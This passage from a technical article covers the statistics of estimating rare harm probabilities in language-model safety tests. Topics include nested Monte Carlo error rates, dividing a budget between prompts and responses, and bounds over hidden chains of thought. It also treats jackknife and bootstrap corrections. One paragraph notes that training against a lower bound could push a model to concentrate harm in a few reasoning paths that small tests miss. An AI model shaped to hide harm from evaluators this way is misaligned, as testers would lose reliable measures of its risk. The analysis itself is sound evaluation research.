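The 1/N term is the variance from sampling prompts, and the 1/M² term is the square of a bias of order 1/M. Let T = NM be the total number of responses. In the first case, the best choice is N proportional to M, and the squared error falls as T^(−1/2). In the second, the best choice is N proportional to M², and the squared error falls as T^(−2/3). Both rates are slower than the 1/T of ordinary Monte Carlo.

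Halving the typical error of an ordinary average takes four times as many responses, while halving that of a smooth nested estimate takes eight times as many. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) gives the equivalent result for a target error ε, which requires N of order 1/ε² and M of order 1/ε, so the total is of order 1/ε³.

Each extra level of nesting makes the error shrink more slowly as the number of samples grows. There is an extra level if a noisy judge scores each response several times and the tester exponentiates the average score. For smooth functions with D levels of inner averaging, Rainforth and colleagues get a squared error of order T^(−2/(D+2)), where T is the total number of samples. Halving the typical error then takes 16 times as many samples for D = 2 and 32 times as many for D = 3.

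These are upper bounds, so Rainforth and colleagues checked them on a problem with a known answer, the average over X of the logarithm of an inner mean. The error fell at the predicted rates. When they held M fixed and increased N, the estimate converged to a wrong value. They also found that the asymptotic rule can be suboptimal at realistic budgets. If N = T^α, the theoretical optimum is α = 2/3, but the best value was about 0.5 for a thousand samples and 0.6 for ten million. A tester with a small budget should therefore use fewer prompts and more responses to each than the rule N ∝ M² would give.

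Their second test involved a step function, which is neither smooth nor Lipschitz. In it, a clinic treats a patient if the estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold, and wants to know how many patients it will treat. The predicted rates appeared here too, though the error fluctuated with M because each simulated treatment either succeeds or fails. Estimating the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds some limit has the same structure. So does a bank's estimate of the share of market scenarios in which a portfolio's expected loss passes a limit. For the standard nested method, *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a bias of order 1/M and computation of order 1/ε³. Multilevel estimators, covered later, bring the computation close to order 1/ε².

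The slower rate applies when the prompts are a sample from a larger population. If the tester cares only about a fixed benchmark, there is no outer sampling error. Rainforth and colleagues show that the tester can then treat the finite set of outer values as separate ordinary problems, with a squared error that falls as 1/T. Each problem still has a bias of order 1/M, but as M grows the bias becomes small compared with the random error.

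### Dividing a budget between prompts and responses

Work on language-model evaluation mostly recommends more prompts. For a plain average, let V_between be the variance of prompt means and V_within the average variance among responses to one prompt. The variance of the estimate is

V_between/N + V_within/(NM) = (M × V_between + V_within)/T,

which is smallest at M = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result under the assumption that new prompts are free. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 analysis of evaluation error, differences between test questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of an accuracy score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, which also favours adding questions.

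Prompts do take time and compute, because people often write or check them by hand and the model has to process each one before it can respond. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) accounts for this compute and finds that the best M grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio of the compute for reading a prompt to the compute for generating a response, so M rises above 1, but slowly.

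The pooled figure A follows the same logic, since its bias and variance depend on the same two terms. When prompts are free, one response to each is the best design. For B that design is the worst possible, because it removes the risk aversion over responses altogether. The best M for B balances variance against bias. Let v be the variance of log μ(X) over prompts, and r the average over prompts of the relative variance Var(W|X)/μ(X)². If M is large enough for the second-order expansion to hold, then

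squared error of B ≈ v/N + r/(NM) + r²/(4M²).

Substituting N = T/M gives vM/T + r/T + r²/(4M²). The derivative with respect to M is zero when v/T = r²/(2M³), so

M = (r²T/(2v))^(1/3) and N = 2vM²/r².

This is the rule N ∝ M² with its constant filled in. For example, with v = 1, r = 100 and a million responses, the tester should use about 585 prompts with 1,710 responses each. The bias is then −0.029 and the typical total error is 0.052. If the prompts do not differ, v is zero and under the formula the whole budget goes to a single prompt. Rainforth and colleagues' error bound is also lowest at N = 1 and M = T in this case.

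The formula requires r and v, which the tester does not know in advance. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* recommends a pilot with tens of prompts and a modest number of responses to each, to compare the variance within and between prompts. This is sensible for the paper's purpose, but a pilot of this size will usually contain no example of a one-in-10,000 harm. The estimate of r is then zero, so the formula gives the smallest possible M when a large one is needed.

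Some prompts can be given more responses than others. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) starts with a prior distribution for each prompt's behaviour and samples each new response from the prompt where it expects a response to be most useful. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the method had sampled only 26% of the prompts after drawing as many responses as there were prompts, and it needed up to four times as many responses to reach them all. Until it samples a prompt, its estimate for that prompt comes entirely from the prior. For very rare harms, the prior would probably still strongly influence the estimate long after that, because the first few hundred responses usually look the same whether the harm probability is 0.0001 or zero.

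### When the logarithm satisfies the conditions

The logarithm has slope 1/w and curvature −1/w², and both grow without limit in magnitude as w approaches zero. If losses are never negative, W and every average of it are at least 1, so the slope and curvature never exceed 1 in magnitude, and the faster rate applies as long as W has finite variance. If the loss has a negative lower bound, we can add a constant to make it nonnegative, which adds the same constant to the entropic risk.

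The conditions do not guarantee a small error. The leading term of the bias bound is half the curvature limit times the average variance of W within prompts, divided by M. In the one-in-10,000 case, that variance is about 48,500, so the bound is 24 at M = 1,000. The bias there cannot exceed 1.164, so the theorem gives no information. The bound falls to 0.1 only at about 240,000 responses per prompt.

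For the average log of the harm probability, W is 0 or 1 and the conditions fail. The slope of the logarithm is 10,000 at p = 0.0001, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* notes the same failure in experimental design, where the inner samples can all miss the narrow region that matters, leaving the logarithm of zero. A single prompt with no harmful responses makes the whole average minus infinity, so adding prompts makes this failure more likely. With 1,000 prompts at p = 0.0001, the tester needs about 99,000 responses to each, or 99 million in total, for a 95% chance that every prompt shows the harm at least once.

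### A million responses

Suppose the tester has 1,000 prompts, each with a harm probability of 0.0001, and draws 1,000 responses to each. Figures A and B are then both 1.164. The logarithm of the mean of W averages 0.302 for each prompt, as it did for the single prompt, and averaging over 1,000 prompts doesn't change this. The estimate of B is therefore 0.86 too low, even after a million responses. Its standard error is only 0.03, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36, far below the true value.

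Pooling the same million responses and taking one logarithm gives a bias of −0.002 and a standard error of 0.07. The next table gives the bias and standard error of B for five ways of dividing a million responses.

| Prompts | Responses to each | Bias of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | −1.110 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −0.862 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10,000 | −0.257 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100,000 | −0.024 | 0.07 |
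| 1 | 1,000,000 | −0.002 | 0.07 |

The designs with the smallest standard errors have the largest biases. A tester who judged the designs by standard error would choose the first row.

Pooling works here because the prompts are identical, so A equals B and every response counts as an independent draw. The biases below are for the three arrangements of harm from the earlier table, again with 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses to each.

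| Where the harm lies | Bias of A | Bias of B | Bias of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, in 1 response out of 10,000 | −0.002 | −0.862 | 0.000 |
| 1 prompt in 100, in 1 response out of 100 | −0.026 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1 prompt in 10,000, in every response | −0.862 | 0.000 | −0.862 |

In the last row, the pooled estimate is as biased after a million responses as after 1,000 responses to a single prompt. The dangerous prompt is missing from nine tests in ten, and more responses to the other prompts cannot reveal it. If the tester draws a million different prompts and one response to each, the bias of A is −0.002 in all three rows. That design's estimate of B averages 0.001 in every row, although the true value of B ranges from 0.001 to 1.164.

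## Likelihoods summed over hidden reasoning, and soft values in training

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before it gives its final answer. One prompt can lead to many different chains of thought, and each makes some answers likelier than others. Statisticians call an unobserved intermediate step of this kind a latent variable. Let x be the prompt, c a chain of thought and a one particular answer. The probability of the answer is an average over everything the model might have written first:

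p(a|x) = E[p(a|x, c)].

The logarithm of p(a|x) is a log-mean-exp with λ = 1. W is p(a|x, c), the probability of the answer a after one chain of thought c, and its mean μ is p(a|x).

A tester can compute W without sampling the answer. One pass through the model gives the probability of each successive word of a, and W is the product of these probabilities. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that scoring a known answer this way gives a less noisy training signal than sampling an answer and checking whether it matches. But the method covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in a great many ways. Tang and colleagues note that adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers generally takes a lot of computation.

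### Lower bounds from one path and from several

By Jensen's inequality, the average of log p(a|x, c) over chains of thought is at most log p(a|x). The bound can be tighter if the chains come from another distribution q(c), for example one that favours chains leading to a. Each chain then needs a weight to correct for the change:

1. Let w(c) = p(a|x, c) p(c|x)/q(c). Its average under q is p(a|x), because q cancels.
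2. By Jensen's inequality, E[log w(c)] ≤ log p(a|x).
3. By Bayes' rule, p(a|x, c) p(c|x) = p(a|x) p(c|x, a), so log w(c) = log p(a|x) − log[q(c)/p(c|x, a)].
4. Averaging under q, the gap in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p(c|x, a).

The posterior p(c|x, a) is the distribution of chains of thought among runs that end in a. The left-hand side of step 2 is the evidence lower bound, and it equals log p(a|x) only if q is the posterior. If q is the model's own distribution of chains, w equals W and the result is the plain Jensen bound.

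Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, tighten the bound by drawing K values of the latent variable and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm:

L_K = E[log((w(c₁) + … + w(c_K))/K)].

L₁ is the evidence lower bound. L_K never falls as K grows, for the same reason that the free-energy bias never grows with the number of runs. If the weights are bounded, L_K converges to log p(a|x). *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) attributes the improvement to the distribution of the averaged weight having less mass near zero, where the logarithm is steepest. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017), in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders*, show that L_K is also an ordinary evidence lower bound for a distribution more complex than q.

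Extra samples help much more when the averaging comes before the logarithm. Burda and colleagues trained models of handwritten digits and measured the average negative log-likelihood of test images, where lower is better. Training with one sample per image gave 86.76. Training with the average of 50 separate logarithms gave 86.35, and training with one logarithm of the average of 50 weights gave 84.78. They estimated all three figures using 5,000 samples per test image, so the figures slightly understate how well the models did.

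### One dangerous path in a hundred

Suppose one chain of thought in 100 makes a harmful answer certain, and any other chain gives that answer a probability of one in a million. The true probability is almost exactly 0.01, and its logarithm is −4.61. The tester samples 10 chains from the model, computes W for each, and takes the logarithm of the mean.

In 90.4% of tests, none of the 10 chains is dangerous and the estimate is −13.82, or one in a million. In 9.1% of tests, one chain is dangerous and the estimate is −2.30, or one in ten. The average over all tests, L₁₀ = −12.71 (about three in a million), is 8.11 below the true value. With a single chain the average is −13.68, so ten chains remove only about a tenth of the bias.

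The size of this bias depends on the probability of the harmful answer after the harmless paths. If that probability were one in a trillion, the true value would hardly change, but nine tests in ten would give −27.6. If it were zero, those tests would give minus infinity.

### Why a lower bound suits training

Someone who trains a model to give a correct answer wants log p(a|x) to rise. If a lower bound on it rises to some level, the true value is at least that high, so the error can only understate how well the model does. The bound is also a well-defined objective, and a trainer can estimate its gradient without bias.

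When the answer is harmful, the same guarantee is of little use, because a probability of at least three in a million could still be one in a hundred, or even certainty. High estimates are more informative. Burda and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that log W̄ exceeds the true value by more than b with probability at most e^(−b). For b = 3 this is 5%, so a tester who gets −2.30 can be 95% confident that the harmful answer has a probability of at least 0.5%. There is no corresponding limit on underestimates, so a low estimate does not show that the model is safe.

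Training a model to avoid a harmful answer by lowering the bound could even make matters worse. A model that has a 0.01 probability of giving the harmful answer after every chain of thought gives it as often as the model in the example, but its L₁ is −4.61, compared with −13.68 for the model in the example. Training could therefore lower L₁ by concentrating the harm in a few chains, where a small test is likely to miss it.

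Tang and colleagues use the bound to train a model to give correct answers. Their method, JEPO, samples several chains of thought, reinforces those that make the reference answer more probable, and raises the probability of that answer after the sampled chains. It needs a reference answer but no program to check the model's own answers, so it can also train on proofs.

They trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers, using four chains per update. The four-sample bound gave noticeably better results than the one-sample bound with the same number of chains. On held-out problems, it did about as well as reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. Increasing the number of samples from 1 to 8 gave more reward for the same departure from the original model. However, because all the chains share one logarithm, the part of the gradient that reinforces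 chains tends to become noisier as their number grows.

JEPO did not work well on proofs when Tang and colleagues divided the log-probability of each answer by the answer's length, a common adjustment in other training methods. In the log-mean-exp, this replaces λ = 1 with λ = 1/length, and the result is no longer a bound on the probability of the answer.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) avoids Jensen bias by leaving out the logarithm. Its method, VeriFree, maximises the average of p(a|x, c), which a sample mean estimates without bias. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, this objective is the same as in training with a checker, but its gradient estimates are less noisy. However, the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so a prompt whose answer the model almost never reaches has very little influence on training. Using the logarithm gives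 such prompts more weight, but their estimates are also the most biased.

### Bracketing the answer from above

A tester who also had an upper bound could see how far the lower bound might be from the truth. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* why upper bounds are harder to get. An upper bound requires ruling out paths to the answer that nobody has found, whereas a lower bound requires only finding some that lead there. Their solution needs one exact draw from the posterior, here a chain of thought drawn from the runs that end in a.

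In the simplest version, the tester averages W over this chain and K − 1 ordinary ones, then takes the logarithm. The result is too high on average. Let W̄ be the mean of W over K ordinary chains, and let μ = p(a|x). Reweighting each set of K ordinary chains by W̄/μ gives the same distribution as putting one posterior chain at a random place among K − 1 ordinary ones. The average of the new estimate is therefore E[(W̄/μ) log W̄]. This exceeds log μ by E[(W̄/μ) log(W̄/μ)], which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so cannot be negative.

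For the example, where the true value is −4.61, the average bounds are as follows.

| Chains of thought | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.68 | −0.001 |
| 10 | −12.71 | −2.24 |
| 100 | −7.75 | −4.04 |
| 1,000 | −4.66 | −4.55 |

With 10 chains, the bounds correspond to probabilities of three in a million and one in nine. The tester can at least see from the wide gap that the lower figure is unreliable, which none of the statistics computed from 10 harmless chains could show. With 1,000 chains, the bounds correspond to 0.95% and 1.06%.

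Bidirectional Monte Carlo, developed by Grosse and colleagues, tightens the bounds by replacing the single jump between ordinary and posterior draws with many small steps. One version raises p(a|x, c) to a power that rises gradually from 0 to 1, adjusts the sample at each power and multiplies the small correction weights together. Running the steps forwards from an ordinary draw gives a lower bound, and running them backwards from the posterior draw gives an upper bound. The computation can continue until the two agree to within, say, one unit of natural logarithm. Grosse and colleagues regard an error of a few units as inconsequential when comparing statistical models, but an error of three units changes a harm probability by a factor of about 20.

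They obtain the posterior draw by simulation. If a program draws a latent variable and then generates data from it, that variable is an exact posterior draw for those data. They knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real-world data. With a reasoning model, the tester is in a better position, because any answer the model generates comes with the chain of thought that led to it. But the tester has no such chain for a harmful answer that the model has not yet given. In the example, getting one takes about 100 runs on average, and by then the number of runs is itself evidence of how rare the answer is.

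The upper bound requires an exact posterior draw. Grosse and colleagues warn that with an approximate draw, the supposed upper bound can fall below the true value if the sampler has missed an important region. If the tester in the example used an ordinary chain by mistake, the "upper bound" would have the same distribution as the lower one. Both would usually be −13.82, and their agreement would look like a precise result.

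*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) extends two-sided bounds to language models. The method writes K responses in parallel, one word at a time. At each step it can copy promising partial responses and drop others. It tracks the weights so that their product still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall average. It picks out the promising responses using learned "twist" functions, which estimate how a partial response is likely to turn out. If the target is harm, the ideal twist is the probability that the finished response will be harmful, given the words so far.

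Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model. They estimated the log probability of a toxic story, counting a story as toxic only if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Ordinary sampling generally produced no toxic stories, so its lower bound was useless. Resampling with learned twists eventually brought the upper and lower bounds close together. Using the twists to choose each next word did so with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and adding resampling to this made no further difference.

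The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, a classifier for finished responses, and computing time to train the twists. The upper bound also requires one exact toxic story. Zhao and colleagues got one by sampling from the original model until a story met the threshold, which could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The bounds are therefore better for checking an estimation method on harms a tester has already seen than for certifying that an unseen harm is rare.

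### Soft values from a few samples

Reinforcement learning often maximises reward minus a penalty of β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The largest value that any model can achieve on a prompt is the soft value

V = β log E[exp(r/β)],

where r is the reward and the average is over responses from the reference model. This is the entropic formula with λ = 1/β and the reward in place of the loss. The optimal model multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp((r − V)/β). An estimate of V therefore gives a target for the probability of every response.

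*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, A*-PO. It draws N responses to each prompt from the reference model and uses the plug-in formula to compute V̂, an estimate of V. It then samples responses from the model in training and fits β log(π/π_ref) to r − V̂, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model assign to a response. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) puts A*-PO and a later method, OAPL, in a common form that uses the same G sampled responses to estimate V and to train the model. In that form, the target multipliers exp((r − V̂)/β) average exactly 1 within each group of G responses. A lone success among eight responses therefore cannot get a multiplier above 8, even if the true success rate is far below one in eight.

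Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, analyse the bias explicitly. Their method estimates Z = E[exp(r/β)] from 24 reference responses per prompt, with β = 0.2, and keeps the estimate fixed throughout training. They bound the bias of its logarithm by

0 ≤ log Z − E[log Ẑ] ≤ σ²/(2Ka²),

where Ẑ is the sample mean, K is the number of reference responses, σ² is the variance of exp(r/β), and a is a positive number that exp(r/β) never falls below. This is the second-order expansion again, with the curvature of the logarithm bounded by 1/a². The bias is of order 1/K, but the constant can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1, a is 1 and exp(r/β) ranges from 1 to 148.

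Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, with reward 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so that log Z is 0.91. With 24 responses, the average estimate of log Z is 0.44. The bias is therefore −0.47, while the bound on its size is 4.5. In 79% of cases, none of the 24 responses is correct and the estimate is zero. If training later produces a correct solution, its target probability is then 148 times its reference probability, when it should be 60 times. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the bias is about −0.02, although the bound is 113. As with estimates of rare harm, the bias is worst when the important outcome seldom appears.

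The effect of this bias depends on where the training responses come from. Cheng and colleagues show that, if the estimate is independent of the training responses, the bias in the gradient is proportional to the bias in log Ẑ times the average gradient of the model's log-probability over those responses. That average is zero when the responses come from the current model, since probabilities sum to 1. In that case, the error shifts every target for a prompt equally and doesn't change the expected gradient. It does change the expected gradient for demonstrations and old responses, which Cheng and colleagues deliberately reuse. Reusing the reference responses for training adds another error of order 1/K, which they show how to remove by leaving each response out of its own estimate.

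In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fixed set of training examples, increasing the number of reference responses from 8 to 32 raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 42.4% to 45.3%. The larger samples reduced both the bias and the random error of the estimate, so the improvement may not come from reducing the bias alone. With a fixed budget of 40 responses per prompt, using 24 for the estimate and 16 for training gave the best result, but the splits also differed in when training started.

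### Log-mean-exp as the objective itself

A finite-sample log-mean-exp need not be an estimate of anything else. Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *DecompRL*, train a model to divide a programming problem into functions and to write several versions of each. Combining the versions gives many candidate programs, and only one has to work. Training on the average reward would ignore this, while training on the maximum would give credit to a successful program only if it was the sole success. They therefore use

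β log((exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_n/β))/n),

which tends to the average reward for large β and to the maximum for small β. The credit for each decision is the difference between this value for all the programs and its value for the programs that did not use that decision.

For whole programs, with β = 0.3 and 16 attempts, a lone success gets a credit of 0.30, each of two successes gets 0.13, and each of eight gets 0.02. With the average reward, the corresponding figures are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.03, so the log-mean-exp greatly favours rare successes. The average of the log-mean-exp objective over repeated samples is β times a K-sample bound with K = n, and it lies below the soft value. The trainer has chosen this finite-sample quantity as the goal, so the "bias" is not an error here, and removing it would change what the model learns.

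The experiments roughly separate the effect of the objective from the effect of dividing programs into functions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on whole programs with the log-mean-exp objective solved 46% of problems within 500,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per problem. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, solved 44%, and the full DecompRL method solved 48%. Within 5,000 tokens per problem, GRPO solved 29%, the log-mean-exp objective on whole programs 28%, and DecompRL 18%.

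## Corrections that use the same fixed sample

A tester who has used up the sampling budget can still try to correct the estimate. Several statistical methods estimate the bias from the existing sample and subtract it. They work well when that sample already contains a fair share of the harm, but none of them can be exact.

### Why no correction is exact

Suppose the tester fixes the number of responses, n, in advance, and each response is harmful with probability p. All the information about p is in the number m of harmful responses, so an estimator is just a list of n + 1 values, T(0) to T(n). Its average over repeated tests is

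E[T] = Σ T(m) × C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n−m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m responses out of n. Every term is a polynomial in p, so the average is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. But log p is not a polynomial. It falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, while a polynomial stays finite. The two can agree at particular values of p, but not at all of them, so every estimator of log p from a fixed sample is biased for some p.

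The same holds for log μ when the loss is 0 or 1, because log μ = log(1 + p(e^λ − 1)) has nonzero derivatives of every order and so is not a polynomial in p.

*The Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (Halmos, 1946) gives a general condition for an unbiased estimate to exist. In *A Black-Box Debiasing Framework for Conditional Sampling*, Cui and Liu (2025) apply the polynomial argument to a probability updated by Bayes' rule, which is a ratio of two polynomials in p. They point out that polynomials can approximate such a ratio as closely as we like, so the bias can be very small even though it can't be zero for every p. The argument also assumes that n is fixed, so choosing the number of draws at random gets around it.

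In the running example, an estimator of log μ must sometimes report an impossible level of risk, even if it only has to be right on average for two models, the one in the example and a harmless one. The harmless model never produces harm, so T(0) must be 0. The example model also produces no harm in 90.5% of tests, so in the remaining 9.5% the estimate must average 1.164/0.0952, or 12.2. But log μ can't exceed 10, even if every response is harmful.

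### Adding back the second-order term

The simplest correction uses the second-order expansion, which puts the bias at about −Var(W)/(2nμ²). The tester replaces the variance and the mean with their sample versions and reports

log W̄ + s²/(2nW̄²),

where s² is the sample variance of W. With enough data, this removes the part of the bias of order 1/n and leaves a remainder of order 1/n². The variance of the estimate hardly changes.

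In the running example, a test with one harmful response has s²/W̄² = 915, so the correction adds 0.46 and raises the estimate from 3.14 to 3.59. The true value is 1.164, so the correction makes an overestimate worse. With no harmful response, s² is zero and the correction adds nothing. On average the correction adds only 0.043, raising the average estimate from 0.302 to 0.344. The same formula with the true variance and mean would add 2.36.

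The correction is estimated least accurately for the samples that need it most, because it depends on the average of exp(2λL), which is even more sensitive to rare losses than μ is. For a normally distributed loss with standard deviation σ, the relative variance is exp(λ²σ²) − 1, which is 1.7 when λσ = 1, 54 when λσ = 2 and about 8,100 when λσ = 3.

Sadana and colleagues test a related method, the optimizer's information criterion, which adds exactly twice as much. It is meant to predict how a decision chosen on one sample will perform on new data, so it has to correct for having chosen the decision on that sample as well as for the bias. In the running example, it would raise the average estimate to 0.387.

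Neuroscientists met this problem when they estimated entropy, a measure of how varied a set of outcomes is, from recordings of nerve cells. The plug-in estimate of entropy is also too low on average. A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (k − 1)/(2n), where k is the number of different outcomes with nonzero probability. In practice k is usually the number of different outcomes seen in the sample, so the correction leaves out any that the sample missed. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, warns that "bias-corrected" estimates can still be badly biased when data are scarce, and that standard confidence intervals then drastically understate the error.

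### The jackknife

The jackknife estimates the bias by checking how the estimate changes when the sample gets slightly smaller. Suppose the average plug-in estimate from n responses is log μ + a/n + b/n² plus smaller terms, for some unknown a and b. Then:

1. Compute log W̄ from all n responses.
2. Leave out each response in turn, compute the logarithm of the mean of the other n − 1, and average these n results.
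3. Report n times the first figure minus (n − 1) times the second.

The a terms cancel, because n × a/n and (n − 1) × a/(n − 1) are equal. What remains is about −b/n².

Nowozin, in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, applied this method to models with hidden variables. He treated the K-sample lower bound on a log-likelihood as an estimate with a bias of order 1/K, and called the corrected version jackknife variational inference. Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018) report in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives* that it gave better estimates of the log-likelihood from fewer samples, but with more variance. The corrected estimate is also no longer a lower bound.

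Without the bound, a corrected estimate can imply a probability above 1. In the earlier example with one dangerous chain of thought in 100, suppose a tester samples ten chains and finds one dangerous. The plug-in estimate is −2.30, but the jackknife changes it to +7.2, the log of a "probability" of about 1,300. If none of the ten is dangerous, the jackknife leaves the estimate at −13.82. On average, the jackknife estimate is −11.84, compared with −12.71 for the plug-in estimate and a true value of −4.61.

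In the one-in-10,000 case, the jackknife returns 0 when no response is harmful and 5.31 when one is. Leaving out a harmless response barely changes the mean, but leaving out the harmful one lowers the logarithm from 3.14 to 0, and step 3 multiplies this effect by nearly 1,000. An estimate of 5.31 corresponds to a harm probability of 0.0092, about 90 times the true probability.

The next table compares the two corrections at three sample sizes. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

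| Responses | Plug-in: bias, typical error | Second-order correction | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.862, 1.27 | −0.820, 1.34 | −0.663, 1.68 |
| 10,000 | −0.257, 0.79 | −0.130, 0.83 | −0.027, 0.88 |
| 100,000 | −0.024, 0.22 | −0.001, 0.22 | +0.001, 0.22 |

At 10,000 responses, the jackknife removes nine tenths of the bias, even though more than a third of the tests contain no harm. But it does so by overshooting in the other tests, and its typical error is larger than that of the uncorrected estimate. At 100,000 responses, both corrections remove almost all of the bias, but the uncorrected bias is only about a tenth of the random error. Neither correction improves a single estimate much at any of these sample sizes. They are more useful when the tester averages many estimates, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

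Higher-order jackknives cancel more terms. *Importance Weighted Hierarchical Variational Inference* (2019) gives the general weights and applies them to an upper bound like the one from a posterior chain of thought. The Jth-order version leaves a bias of order 1/n^(J+1). The second-order version combines average logarithms from subsets of n, n − 1 and n − 2 responses, with weights n²/2, −(n − 1)² and (n − 2)²/2. For n = 1,000 the weights are 500,000, −998,001 and 498,002. Weights this large magnify tiny differences between the averages. In the running example, the estimate is about 7.0 with one harmful response and 2.5 with two, so a second harmful response lowers the estimated risk.

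Averaging over subsets can also reduce variance. In *U-Statistics for Importance-Weighted Variational Inference*, Burroni, Takatsu and colleagues (2023) compare dividing a sample into separate batches with averaging over many overlapping batches of the same size. Using every possible batch never increases the variance and usually reduces it, but is rarely practical. They instead shuffle the sample ℓ times and divide it afresh each time, which achieves at least a fraction 1 − 1/ℓ of the possible reduction. The bias stays the same because it depends only on the batch size.

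### Resampling the observed losses

The ordinary bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population. The tester draws n losses from the n observed ones, with replacement, computes the plug-in estimate, and repeats this many times. The average of the resampled estimates usually lies below the original estimate, and the gap estimates the bias. The corrected figure is twice the original estimate, minus the average of the resampled estimates.

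If one of the 1,000 sampled responses is harmful, about 37% of the resamples don't include it. The resampled average is 2.20, so the estimated bias is −0.94 and the corrected estimate is 4.07. If the observed sample contains no harmful responses, neither does any resample, so the correction is zero.

Some researchers report the resampled average itself, which is the bootstrap in Sadana and colleagues' comparison. This adds a second downward bias to the first. In the running example, its average over tests is 0.21, which is worse than no correction.

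Cui and Liu extend the idea by resampling from the resamples. With three levels, their formula is three times the original estimate, minus three times the average after one resampling, plus the average after two. They prove that k levels give a bias of order n^(−k) and a variance that stays of order 1/n. The theorem concerns probabilities updated by Bayes' rule and requires the likelihood to lie between two positive limits. The bound on the bias contains the factor (r²/n)^k, where r is the ratio of the upper limit to the lower. If a bound of the same form held for log μ, with W in place of the likelihood, r would be about 22,000 in the running example, and extra levels would tighten the bound only for samples larger than about 485 million.

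Leave-one-out cross-validation errs in the opposite direction. It starts from the fact that the entropic risk is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

E[t + (exp(λ(L − t)) − 1)/λ].

For each response, the tester computes the best t from the other responses and evaluates the expression on the response left out. Any t other than the true best one makes the expression too high on average, so the estimate is also too high on average. Even so, Sadana and colleagues found in one test that the estimate fell below the true risk in more than 75% of samples. In the one-in-10,000 case, nine tests in ten give zero. When one response is harmful, the method returns 24.2 on the scale of log μ, more than twice the possible maximum. The average over all tests is 2.21, well above the true 1.164.

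Median-of-means, a method designed to resist outliers, is even worse here. The tester splits the 1,000 responses into 31 blocks, computes the entropic risk of each and reports the median. The result is zero unless at least 16 blocks contain harm, so the method discards rare harm that is in the sample.

### Fitting a distribution before resampling

Sadana and colleagues replace the observed losses with a smooth distribution fitted to them. A fitted distribution can produce losses larger than any in the sample. In the December 2024 version of their paper, the procedure is as follows:

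1. Fit a distribution Q to the n observed losses.
2. Compute the exact entropic risk of Q.
3. Draw n losses from Q, compute their plug-in entropic risk, and repeat many times.
4. Take the median gap between the exact risk of Q and these plug-in estimates.
5. Add this median gap to the plug-in estimate from the real data.

The correction aims for an estimate that is too high about as often as too low, which differs from being right on average. For Q they use a mixture of normal distributions, because its entropic risk has a simple formula, so step 2 needs no simulation. They prove that the corrected estimate converges to the true risk as n grows, provided the tails of both the true and the fitted distributions fall fast enough for W to have finite variance.

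The choice of fit matters more than the resampling. A standard maximum-likelihood fit makes the observed losses as probable as possible, so it mostly describes ordinary losses. In a test with a mixture of two normal distributions and 1,000 to 500,000 losses, the correction from this fit was too small, so Sadana and colleagues designed two fits that give more weight to the tail.

The first divides the data into bins and computes the plug-in entropic risk of each. It then adjusts the mixture until bins of simulated losses show a similar spread of risks. This takes a lot of computation. The second, which takes less, records the largest loss in each bin and finds a normal distribution whose largest draws match these maxima. That distribution gets half the weight in the mixture, and the other half goes to a single point, placed so that the overall mean is right.

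The comparison used three projects whose losses were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity, with a risk aversion of 3 and 10,000 losses per sample. Over 1,000 samples, all the existing methods except the high average of cross-validation significantly underestimated the risk of the two larger projects. Matching the bins removed much of the bias, while matching the maxima overestimated the risk. For a safety test, overestimating the risk is probably better than underestimating it, but it could lead a tester to reject an acceptable model.

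One insurance application used the correction to decide how cautious a pricing model should be. Without it, the usual validation method could select settings that left the insurer with significantly more risk on new data. The correction raised the recommended premiums.

### When the sample contains no harm

The next table gives estimates of log μ in the running example, where the true value is 1.164.

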